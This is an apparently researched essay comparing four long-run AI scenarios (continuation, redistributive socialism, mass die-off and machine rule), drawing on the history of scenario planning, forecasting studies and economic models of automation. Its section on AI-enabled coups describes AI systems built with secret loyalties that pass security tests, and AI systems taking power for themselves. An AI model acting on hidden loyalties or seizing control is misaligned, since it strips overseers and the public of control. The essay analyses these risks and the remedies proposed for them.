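# Four long-run futures with AI compared: continuation, redistributive socialism, mass die-off and machine rule

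## Scenario planning and how it differs from prediction

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write a small set of contrasting scenarios, each an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, and test their decisions against all of them. They use the scenarios to prepare, without claiming that any of them will happen, whereas a forecast states what will happen, with a probability and a date, so that others can later score it. Military strategists developed scenario planning after the Second World War, and companies and governments took it up from the 1960s onwards.

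The future of advanced AI is hard to predict because the possibilities that people seriously discuss differ in kind, not only in degree. Those discussions often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Authors draw the line in different places, and *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) treats the passage from narrow to general intelligence as a spectrum. Another recurring term is the labour share, the part of national income that people receive as pay for work; the rest goes to the owners of capital. If AGI did most of the work, the labour share could fall a long way, and much would then depend on who owned the machines and who controlled them.

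Four scenarios cover the main possibilities. In continuation, humans stay in charge, private ownership and markets persist, and most people have no large claim on the income that machines produce. A fall in labour's share of income would hit most households directly, because they live on wages. In redistributive socialism, humans also stay in charge, but most people live mainly on a guaranteed share of what machines produce, which may come as a state transfer or through public ownership of the machines. In a mass die-off, at least a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) dies within about five years from causes in which AI plays a part, with extinction as the extreme case. Under machine rule, most people survive, but AI systems have the final say on major matters and humans cannot take it back. This scenario is defined by who has control, so life under it might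 be comfortable or wretched. The set of four has no known single author and most closely resembles the four generic futures of the futures scholar Jim Dator.

### From nuclear war to the oil market

The American strategist Herman Kahn worked in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, credits him with refining scenario planning there as a tool for group decisions. Kahn's main subject was nuclear war between the superpowers. No such war had happened, so he had no record to extrapolate from and wrote out hypothetical courses of events instead. FARSIGHT's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes the scenarios in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which included casualty estimates and accounts of how survivors would live and rebuild.

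In 1961 Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank where he extended the technique to social and economic questions. The institute's *The Use of Scenarios* advises scenario writers to aim for plausibility but not to limit themselves to the most probable course, because history often takes turns that observers would have called implausible. A parallel school developed in France around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) write in *Living in the Futures* that the American school came to attach likelihoods to its scenarios, while the French concentrated on what ought to happen.

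The oil company Royal Dutch Shell borrowed from both without fully following either. In 1965 it had introduced a computerised system, the Unified Planning Machinery, which planned six years ahead on the assumption that existing trends would continue. That year it also asked Ted Newland, a Shell veteran, to think about the future, and gave him almost no other instructions. In 1967 Newland and Pierre Wack, a planner from Shell's French company, joined an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. The archival history *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) reports that the exercise produced two pictures of the year 2000, one of a harmonious world of free trade and the other of a "world of internal contradictions" full of protectionism and state intervention.

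Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that his early attempts at Shell failed. For the French market, he combined two known uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise its oil rules. The four resulting scenarios led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. A later set for the whole company was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers still could not use it.

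The work changed when Wack's team began to separate what was uncertain from what was in effect already settled. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain over the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, anyone who knows the river can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week after the rain. His team looked for the equivalent in oil. For each exporting country, they asked how much oil it had left and how much revenue it could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the revenue. Saudi Arabia could pump far more, but it would earn money it had no use for, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than cash in a bank. The growth in supply that every oil company was counting on was therefore against the interests of the countries that had to provide it.

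In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top management two families of scenarios. The first assumed that oil supply would be disrupted and explored different responses. The second assumed that supply would somehow be sufficient and spelled out what that required. One scenario in the second family, the "three-miracles" scenario, required large discoveries in every oil province at once, exporters willing to deplete their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. Managers who believed in business as usual could see what they were assuming.

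### Did Shell predict the oil shock?

In October 1973 Arab exporters imposed an oil embargo, and prices soared. Shell's 1972 scenarios had put the disruption in 1975, when an existing price agreement was due for renegotiation. The scenarios became famous, and people often say that Shell predicted the crisis, which overstates what the company knew. By 1973 Wack's team regarded a steep rise in prices as certain, but he writes that they did not know when it would come, how high prices would go or how governments and companies would react. To allow for the uncertain date, they simulated the shock before, during and after an economic downturn. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which it arrived five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

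The statement by Wack's team gave no date, price or probability, so it was not a forecast in the sense defined above. It was still more than one possibility among several, because the team had made up its mind about the direction. They reasoned well about a pressure that was already building, and managers thought about a supply shock before one happened. Shell (2024) itself describes the benefit as mental preparation. Even that somewhat overstates it, because Wack found in the months after the 1972 presentations that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them.

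Most of this evidence comes from Shell or from people who worked on the scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* treats the story of Shell's foresight as partly myth, and mentions a 1967 study in which BP also expected OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, to constrain supply. It also argues that Shell used scenarios to persuade governments and the public that oil companies had a lasting role. If so, scenarios can serve the interests of whoever writes them, which matters when the writers build or sell AI.

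### The same question as a forecast and as a scenario

Take an invented example. An economist states in 2026 that there is a 70% chance that the labour share in the United States will be below one half in 2040. The claim is definite, and in time the official statistics will settle whether the event happened. A single miss would not refute the economist, because 70% forecasts ought to miss three times in ten. Judging the economist takes many forecasts and a scoring rule. The most common is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

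- labour share below one half: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- labour share at or above one half: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The rule also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the economist believes the probability is 70%, saying so gives an expected score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), while claiming certainty gives 0.30. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

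A scenario on the same subject might describe AI systems taking over most office work during the 2030s. A few firms own the systems, the labour share drops below one half, and a government that used to raise most of its revenue from taxes on wages can no longer pay for pensions and hospitals. The scenario has no probability attached. It would not be refuted if the labour share had barely moved by 2040, because nobody predicted that the share would fall.

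The story can still be bad. It may be inconsistent, for instance if firms' sales to households keep growing after most households have lost their income. It may also be irrelevant to the decision at hand, or so familiar that it changes nobody's mind. The proper test is whether it improves decisions. A finance ministry that works through this scenario might notice how much its pension promises depend on wages and start to widen the tax base, which could help even if the labour share fell only slightly. This test is much looser than a Brier score because a scenario gives no date or number to check, so bad scenarios are harder to weed out than bad forecasts.

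### Why long horizons favour scenarios

Wack thought that forecasts were usually right, because the world usually changes little from one year to the next. He thought this made them dangerous, because people come to rely on them and they fail at turning points, when a good forecast would be most useful. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

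That error was over a single year, and errors compound over decades. If one economist expects annual growth of 2% and another expects 4%, their forecasts of the economy's size differ by about a tenth after five years. After fifty years, the first expects the economy to be 2.7 times as large as today's and the second expects it to be 7.1 times as large. Feedback on long-range forecasts also comes too late to be of use. A weather forecaster finds out tomorrow whether today's forecast was right, but someone who makes 25-year forecasts may see only one round of results in a career.

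Forecasts about society can also change what happens, because people hear them and respond. A warning that HIV will infect much of a population may lead people to take precautions that prevent those infections. A widely believed forecast that AI systems will soon escape human control could lead to strict regulation that keeps them under control. It could also convince rival states that they must develop the technology first. This is less of a problem for scenarios, because their writers want people to act on them and lose nothing if the bad outcome doesn't happen.

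Avin surveys methods for thinking about the future of AI and finds that books by specialists contain good arguments but poor predictions. He attributes the poor predictions to biases, partial perspectives, trends that break and feedback that nobody noticed. He thinks expert surveys are best read as evidence of current beliefs. He is more hopeful about workshops, scenarios and role-play, provided they are realistic and draw on data.

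### A 25-year test of expert forecasts

Hardly anyone has tested long-range forecasting. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, is a small study of questions that Philip Tetlock had put to 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The last of these questions came due in 2022. In both years the forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes. Some forecasters specialised in the subject (15 in nuclear proliferation across the two years, nine in borders), and the rest were well-educated people from other fields.

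The researchers compared both groups with two mechanical rules. One always answers "no change". The other always gives the frequency with which change in fact occurred, which nobody could have known in advance, so beating it is a real achievement. These are the average Brier scores for the 25-year questions:

| | Nuclear proliferation | Border changes and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which change occurred | 12% | 23% |
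| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Rule: actual frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Rule: no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Specialists forecast nuclear proliferation better than non-specialists did. They gave the countries that went nuclear within 25 years (India, Pakistan and North Korea) an average probability of 72%, against 52% from non-specialists, and raised fewer false alarms. They did no better than non-specialists on border changes, giving those that happened an average probability of 37%, against 41%. Accuracy also fell about two and a half times as fast with longer time horizons for borders as it did for proliferation. Extrapolating the trend, the researchers expect border forecasts to be no better than a constant 50% just beyond fifty years.

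The claim that nothing can be forecast 25 years ahead looks too strong, since even the border forecasts beat both mechanical rules. But half of the evidence contradicts the claim that experts can be trusted with such questions. Neither result is strong evidence, because there were few forecasters, they spent only about a minute on each country, and all the nuclear surprises came from just three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that they picked slow-moving subjects that gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

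Their most plausible explanation for the difference is that the engineering needed for a bomb is far better understood than the politics that change a border. If that is right, experts should be able to forecast some questions about AI better than others. How much computing power the world will have in ten years depends on factories and power stations that take years to build. Questions about who will own the machines, and whether voters will demand a share of their output, look much more like the border questions.

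A forecaster's good record on ordinary events would be little evidence of being right about the gravest scenarios, mass die-off and machine rule. Like nuclear war, they have no past frequency to start from. In 1997, forecasters gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Proliferation specialists put it at 5% and the other forecasters at 13%. The specialists scored better because no such weapon was used. Had a nuclear war broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse across the 10-year and 25-year questions, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better).

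## How to divide the long-run future into four scenarios

A small set of scenarios leaves out almost everything that could happen, so the method planners use to build it determines which futures they notice. They can combine two uncertain factors in a grid, sort the futures that people already imagine, or ask a series of yes-or-no questions. The set of continuation, redistributive socialism, mass die-off and machine rule comes from yes-or-no questions, and the other two methods would have highlighted different possibilities.

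### Crossing two driving forces

A common method starts from driving forces, the uncertain factors that determine which scenario happens. Planners pick the two that seem most important, give each two opposite outcomes, and write a story for each of the four combinations. Pierre Wack's first scenarios for the French gas market came from such a grid and did not help anyone at Shell, so the choice of forces matters a great deal.

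The American writer Peter Frase (2011) assumes in *Four Futures* that machines can do all the labour the economy needs. The essay, written for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* and later expanded into a book, describes four scenarios that differ in two ways. Energy and raw materials may be plentiful enough for everyone to live well, or ecological limits may keep them scarce. People may share wealth as equals, or an elite may control it.

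| | Abundance | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Communism | Socialism |
| Hierarchy | Rentism | Exterminism |

Frase's model for communism is *Star Trek*, where a device called a replicator makes any object on demand and people work only at what they enjoy. Rentism has the same replicators, but a few owners hold the patents and copyrights, and everyone else pays them a fee for each thing they make. Frase points out that this arrangement undermines itself, because people without jobs cannot pay the fees. In his socialism nobody has to work, but resources are too scarce for unlimited consumption. He told Karlin in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe* that the government would therefore plan what people consume and leave production to the machines. Each person might receive an allowance of energy and materials, which they could trade. In exterminism the rich no longer need workers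 and will not share the scarce resources, so they wall themselves off and may eventually kill everyone else.

Given Frase's starting assumption, every outcome fits somewhere on the grid, and planners have to consider scenarios they might prefer to avoid. The grid doesn't guarantee interesting results, though. Green (2018), in *Book Review*, recalls scenario exercises that produced "plausible, but rather unexciting, futures" and wasted a lot of time on memorable names. He thinks Frase did better partly because one of the axes is political.

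Frase says that both axes are scales, with many points between the extremes. A reviewer in Commonweal doubts that abundance could ever be complete, because no machine can copy the best location in a city or the most powerful posts in government. Frase had partly conceded this, since he expects reputation and esteem to stay scarce even under communism. A larger gap for the question of AI is that neither axis covers whether people or machines are in control, so the grid has no cell for machine rule. A third axis would add it but would raise the number of scenarios to eight.

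### Sorting the futures that people already imagine

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, began as a forecaster of the ordinary kind. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, recalls assuming that there was one true future and that good data and models would reveal it. He kept meeting confident statements about the future that contradicted each other, although each made sense if he accepted its premises. So he began to study the statements themselves. He gathered them from corporate and government plans, politicians' speeches, science fiction, opinion polls, his own students, and the final chapters in which authors allow themselves to speculate. Then he grouped them by the assumptions they shared, and ended with four piles:

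- continuation, or "continued growth": the economy keeps growing, as nearly every government officially expects
- collapse: society falls to a lower level of development or dies out, whatever the cause
- discipline: people decide that growth is harmful or cannot last, and reorganise life around survival, fair distribution and shared values
- transformation: technology, with AI and genetic engineering to the fore, turns humanity into something new

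A group that wants to use the types writes its own version of each. In August 2006, Dator's colleagues fitted out four large rooms at a convention centre as four versions of Hawaii in 2050 and led more than 500 residents through them. Each participant spent 45 minutes in each of two futures. The number of futures can vary. For a class on space exploration, Dator wrote five because growth needed two versions, one under American military dominance and one under global corporations. But he advises against dropping a type. Clients have usually wanted to drop collapse, and he thinks they should consider all four equally because he believes they are equally probable in the long run.

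Sorting has the advantage of starting from what people actually believe, including people no planning team would invite. But it can find only futures that somebody has already imagined, and another scholar might have grouped them differently. Dator does not say how many images he collected, and he does not compare his sorting with anyone else's. His claim that nearly all the images fall into four types is an experienced scholar's judgement rather than a measurement.

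### Branching on yes-or-no questions

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each corresponding to a different answer to open mathematical questions about how hard certain computing problems are. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak borrowed this format in *Five Worlds of AI* to ask similar questions about AI.

They begin with whether AI soon runs out of steam. If it does, the result is AI-Fizzle, in which AI disappoints much as nuclear power did. If AI keeps advancing, they ask whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form. If it does, AI is a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, which leads to Futurama if it goes well and AI-Dystopia if it goes badly. If civilisation changes beyond recognition, AI systems are in effect a new species. The world is then Singularia if they treat people kindly, and Paperclipalypse if they wipe people out.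 (That name comes from a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.)

Branching is more flexible than a grid because each question can concern a different subject and a branch can stop early. Once AI has fizzled, there is no need to ask whether it treats people kindly. This is why the tree has five end points rather than the eight that three yes-or-no questions could have produced.

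The tree works only if people can agree on the answers, and "did it go well?" is hard to agree on. Futurama and AI-Dystopia are based on the same technology, and Aaronson and Barak accept that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. The physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where they would put a world where everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that it could be Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one sees such a life as heaven, hell or neither. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Five Worlds of AI* objected that the categories lump together many different worlds, and that examples chosen for being far apart give a false impression of the categories.

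### What changes as the set grows

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, the economist Anton Korinek (2023) describes three scenarios that differ only in the speed of technical progress. In business as usual, workers whom AI displaces move into new and generally more productive jobs. In the other two, AI becomes able to do all human work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), after 20 years in one and after five in the other. Having only three scenarios let Korinek and his colleague Donghyun Suh run each through an economic model. Wages rise at first in all three, but in the two AGI scenarios output grows much faster and wages collapse as AGI comes near.

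That would be hard to do for dozens of futures. But neither ownership nor control varies across Korinek's three scenarios. He treats compensation for lost wages as something for governments to design, so either AGI scenario could end in continuation or redistributive socialism, depending partly on policy. AI systems don't kill people or take over in any of the three. A set of three also has a middle scenario, and Korinek labels his, the 20-year case, "baseline", which may lead readers to treat it as a forecast.

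The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wanted a wider range. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI advances fast or gradually and whether one developer dominates. The researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine that were reasonably independent. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 combinations. They discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest, and revised the scenarios with advice from 20 experts.

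Most of what they discarded was no great loss, but one omission reflects the purpose of the scenarios. CFG left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says such futures are not unlikely, but it left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is reasonable in a tool for preparing governments, but anyone who took the five scenarios as a guide to what is probable would get too dark a picture.

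Larger sets of scenarios can show differences in how people live. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In Benevolent Dictator, an AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve. In Protector God, the AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists. In Zookeeper, the AI keeps some humans alive, and they feel like caged animals. All three could count as machine rule, though people would prefer some to others.

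But large sets are hard to use. Four scenarios make six pairs to compare, twelve make 66, and sixty make 1,770. Tegmark's twelve do not come from a fixed list of questions, so it is also hard to tell whether a thirteenth is missing. *60+ Possible Futures*, an online list in eight groups, does not compare its entries. Its compiler offered to add any new suggestion with at least a 0.01% chance of happening. Nobody could test a pension system against every future on the list, but a long list is useful for checking a short one. For example, one reader contributed "Powergrab with AI", a future that fits poorly into the set of four.

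A large collection of scenarios can also mislead. Globaia's *How It Could Go* places 26 futures on scales of human control and wellbeing, and notes that most of them involve giving up control. The count reflects which futures people have described, so it isn't evidence that humans will probably lose control.

### How the four scenarios compare with Dator's types

The four scenarios match Dator's types only loosely.

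| Scenario | Nearest type | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Continued growth | Continuation depends on who owns the machines, and the economy may grow or stagnate |
| Redistributive socialism | Discipline | Discipline answers limits to growth, while redistributive socialism relies on plentiful machine output |
| Mass die-off | Collapse | Collapse can have any cause and need not kill many people |
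| Machine rule | Transformation | Supporters of transformation welcome it, while people may hate machine rule |

Continuation fits best. In the corporate version of growth that Dator wrote for his space class, more people than ever are rich, and a "gigantic underclass" has little or no work. That is very close to a world in which machines produce plenty and most people have no claim on it.

Discipline and redistributive socialism are both concerned with fair distribution, but for different reasons, and Frase's grid helps to separate them. His socialism, where people ration scarce resources, is a kind of discipline. Under his communism, machines produce plenty, so people don't need to ration and can share the output without giving up growth or adopting a common creed.

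Transformation is harder to place because Dator does not say who makes the decisions. In his space class, artificially intelligent beings do almost all the work and the old political systems have faded. If the machines make the decisions and humans cannot take them back, this is machine rule. If humans can still overrule the machines, it is redistributive socialism or continuation, depending on how people get their income.

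Dator also refuses to call collapse a worst case. He argues that some people would welcome a simpler life and that every disaster has winners. This view is useful in a workshop, where people might otherwise refuse to think about collapse at all, but it is much harder to accept when the collapse is a mass die-off.

### The sorting test

To decide which scenario an imagined future belongs to, choose a date and ask these questions in order, stopping at the first yes:

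1. Does at least a tenth of humanity die within about five years, from causes in which AI plays a part? If so, it is a mass die-off.
2. Do AI systems hold a final say on major matters that humans cannot take back? If so, it is machine rule.
3. Do most people live mainly on a guaranteed share of machine-made output? If so, it is redistributive socialism.

If every answer is no, the scenario is continuation. "Most" and "mainly" both mean more than half. A share is guaranteed if people have a right to it whether or not they have a job.

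The order of the questions matters because a future can meet several of these conditions at once. Of the eight possible sets of answers to the three yes-or-no questions, four count as mass die-off, two as machine rule, and one each as redistributive socialism and continuation. The label "mass die-off" therefore doesn't specify who governs the survivors, and "machine rule" doesn't specify whether people receive a guaranteed income. Deaths come first because they can't be undone. Control comes before income because rulers whom nobody can remove could stop the payments at any time.

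Some futures are hard to classify. Suppose the owners in Frase's rentism realise their customers have run out of money. They accept a tax on profits, and the government uses it to pay every household an unconditional income that covers most of its spending. Nobody has died and humans are in charge, but most people now live mainly on a guaranteed share of machine output. This future counts as redistributive socialism, even though a small class still owns all the machines and Frase would call the society a form of barbarism. If people had to do pointless work for the money, which Frase also considers possible, the share would not be guaranteed and the future would count as continuation. The test depends on how people get their income rather than who owns the machines, so someone who thinks socialism requires common ownership will dislike the result.

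Tegmark's Gatekeeper scenario is hard to classify using the question about control. A superintelligent AI stops anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes with human affairs as little as it can. People still elect governments and set taxes, but they cannot overrule the AI on building another superintelligence, so technological progress stays blocked forever. This probably counts as machine rule, because humanity has permanently lost a decision that shapes most of its future. Someone who thinks "major matters" has to mean more than one matter could fairly disagree.

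The test's most uncomfortable result is that it classifies a slow version of exterminism as continuation, though it would be one of the worst events in history. Suppose the rich withdraw behind walls with their machines and two billion people die of neglect over forty years. About 250 million people would die in any five years, or about 3% of today's population, which is below the threshold for a mass die-off. It isn't machine rule, because the rich are human and hold the final say, and it isn't redistributive socialism, because the poor have no guaranteed income. Any threshold would produce some case like this. Counting deaths over a longer period would catch this one, but would also catch slow declines that have little in common with a sudden catastrophe. It is better to keep the threshold and state the number of deaths along with the label.

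### What the four scenarios hide

A mass die-off is an event, while continuation, redistributive socialism and machine rule are ways of running a society. Any die-off short of extinction would leave survivors who need some kind of government and economy. If a tenth of humanity died, for example, more than seven billion people would still be alive.

One scenario can also follow another, as Aaronson and Barak say of their own worlds. In a passage that Green quotes, Frase imagines that the rich, having killed everyone else, could dismantle their drones and surveillance, and their descendants could live in equality and plenty, which he calls "communism". Frase adds that, as a descendant of Europeans in the United States, he benefits from a genocide. Someone who looked only at the final society would see one of the most attractive futures in the grid. The test therefore needs a date, and a full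 description of a future may need more than one label.

Continuation has a different weakness, because it covers whatever futures the other scenarios leave out. AI might stall, as in AI-Fizzle or in CFG's Plateau scenario, where a shortage of good training data stops progress. CFG had progress levelling off by late 2026, which was too early, but AI could still stall at a higher level. People might also choose to halt AI permanently. Tegmark's twelve scenarios include a surveillance state that bans certain research and a return to an Amish-like way of life, and *60+ Possible Futures* adds an international treaty that limits computing power.

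The test classifies all of these as continuation, along with a world where machines do nearly everything and their owners keep the proceeds. These outcomes are very different for workers. If AI stalls, most people may keep their wages, and a pension system that depends on taxing wages may survive. If AI advances and ownership stays as it is, people could lose both. Anyone who plans for continuation therefore needs to say how far AI has advanced and, if it stopped, whether it could go no further or people halted it.

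### Dictatorship with the help of AI

The most serious case that the four scenarios obscure is a human dictatorship that relies on AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Until now, anyone taking over a country has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. If AI systems can do those people's jobs, their refusal no longer matters. Aaronson and Barak see the same danger in AI-Dystopia, where people lose the power to refuse or subvert orders.

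Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into their systems, which would pass security tests, enter service in the armed forces and later act on those loyalties. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive control of an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use it to gain power until they were ready to stage a coup. The remedies they propose include auditing systems for secret loyalties, setting rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, and giving more than one group access to the most capable systems.

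This is reasoning about systems more capable than people across a broad range of work, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. The argument still exposes a flaw in the sorting test. A dictator is human, so the answer to the question about control is no. If the dictator guarantees everyone a comfortable income, the test classifies the outcome as redistributive socialism, and otherwise as continuation. Yet almost everyone would have lost control of their society, perhaps as permanently as under machine rule, because AI guards need not grow old or change sides.

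It is also unclear whether a human dictatorship would last or soon give way to machine rule. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that people who seize power this way have to trust their AI systems and cannot easily use other humans to keep those systems in check. If the systems had goals of their own, they would have an unusually good opportunity to take power for themselves. But the commenter accepts that if the systems did hand power to the plotters, that would be some evidence that the systems do as people tell them.

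A fifth scenario would distinguish this case, but it would overlap with continuation and redistributive socialism, because a dictator has to choose some way of distributing income. A simpler remedy is to also ask, whenever the test gives either of those scenarios, whether the population could remove the people in charge.

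## Continuation: markets and private ownership persist

Property, markets and human-run governments survive under continuation, but most people may no longer live on wages. Workers in the United States now receive about 55% of what the economy produces. Those who lost that income and owned no machines would have to rely on savings, relatives or whatever modest welfare payments remained.

Whether wages hold up depends partly on how much human work machines can do, and partly on how fast people build the machines.

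### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh set out the model behind Korinek's scenarios in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' expressions. They rank the tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot.

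Korinek and Suh assume that people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises as computing improves. They also assume that the tasks are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. For example, a hospital with unlimited machine-written records still needs people to do the tasks that machines can't.

Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes people out of the automated tasks and crowds them into the others. At first the gain in output matters more, and later the crowding does. Their formula gives these results for an economy with ten units of capital and one unit of labour, using the same degree of complementarity as their simulations:

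| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 70% of tasks, then falls by more than two-thirds by the time they can do 90%. At about 91% (ten-elevenths, because capital is ten of the economy's eleven units), labour stops being scarce, because there are more than enough people to do the 9% of tasks that machines can't. An extra worker then adds no more than an extra unit of capital, so the two earn the same.

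More capital postpones that point. With a hundred units of capital instead of ten, labour stays scarce until machines can do 99% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which eventually lowers wages, and capital accumulation, which raises them. If some human tasks are always too complex for machines, and machines take over the remaining tasks slowly enough, wages can rise forever. With their chosen parameters, "slowly enough" means less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. That figure deserves little weight, because the same parameters give capital a return of 50% a year (before wear and tear) in a fully automated economy. If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek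 stresses that wages may fall even without full automation if automation goes too fast.

In the business-as-usual simulation, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2%. In the 20-year AGI simulation, the wage ends up almost two-thirds below its starting level and stays there while output grows by 18% a year. In the five-year version, wages collapse after about three years. Korinek and Suh also simulate a sudden burst of automation, for example of office work, that leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse here too but start to recover around the ninth year, when people have built enough capital to make labour scarce again.

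The model has only one household, which does all the work and owns all the capital. When its wages collapse, it keeps getting richer from its investments. The results therefore show what might happen to wages, but not to people who own nothing.

### How pay can rise while labour's share falls

Whether workers lose depends on how easily machines can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, capital and labour mainly need each other, and when it is above one, they mainly replace each other. Suppose that output Y depends on capital K and labour L as follows, which gives an elasticity of two:

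Y = (0.5K^0.5 + 0.5L^0.5)^2

Suppose labour stays fixed at 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the rate at which output rises with labour, which here is half the square root of Y. With one unit of capital, output is 1 and the wage is 0.5, so labour's share is 50%. With 100 units, output is (5 + 0.5)², or 30.25, and the wage is 2.75, so labour's share falls to about 9%. Workers earn 5.5 times as much, while the owners of capital earn 55 times as much (27.5 instead of 0.5).

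Other elasticities give very different results, even though all three economies start from the same point. The table shows what happens when capital grows from 1 to 100:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (machines replace people poorly) | 1 → 1.98 | 0.5 → 1.96 | 50% → 99% |
| 2 (easily) | 1 → 30.25 | 0.5 → 2.75 | 50% → 9% |
| Infinite (perfectly) | 1 → 50.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 50% → 1% |

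With perfect substitution, Y = 0.5K + 0.5L, and adding machines doesn't change the wage. Wages fall if an economy moves from the second row to the third. Suppose a country has 100 units of capital and pays a wage of 2.75, and engineers then develop machines that can do everything its workers do. Output rises from 30.25 to 50.5, but the wage falls 82%, to 0.5, because no employer has a reason to pay a person more than it costs to get the same work from a machine.

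In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht points out that most estimates from real economies put the elasticity well below one, which is closer to the first row. As societies accumulated capital, its returns fell fast enough to keep its share of income from rising sharply. But the machines in those economies could do only part of what people do, so the estimates are weak evidence about machines that could do all of it.

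### The case that wealth will concentrate

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in a 2013 book that capital tends to become concentrated among the rich. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. They accept the usual objection to Piketty, that when production needs both capital and labour, the rich lower their own returns by saving. Full automation would remove this limit, because new machines would no longer need scarce workers to go with them.

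Differences in saving would then lead to large differences in wealth. If two families with equal fortunes both earn 10% a year, and one reinvests nine-tenths of its returns while the other reinvests half, their fortunes grow by 9% and 5% a year. After fifty years the first family is 6.5 times as rich as the second, and after a century it is 42 times as rich. A third family that lives on wages and owns nothing has no returns to reinvest. Patel expects full automation to leave the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors in control of the galaxies, and Trammell and Patel see no obvious solution.

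Trammell adds two concerns in *will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview from the research organisation Forethought. The first is that high returns increasingly come from private investments that ordinary savers cannot buy. The second is that poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. Cheap labour has helped many poor countries attract factories, but it would be worth little if machines were even cheaper.

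*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) makes the more political argument that states and other powerful institutions treat people well partly because they need their work, and that AI would weaken this incentive while making those already in power harder to displace. "Capital" here includes data centres and factories as well as money. A revised version, *The Intelligence Curse*, describes AI as making capital an ever more general substitute for labour. People without capital would lose their bargaining power along with their wages, and talented outsiders would have fewer ways to rise.

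The argument about incentives is plausible but incomplete. Democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, largely because those people vote and because most workers expect to retire. Voters could keep their political power after losing their jobs, though this is less clear if the government no longer depended on them for its army, police and tax revenue.

### Why wealth might concentrate less

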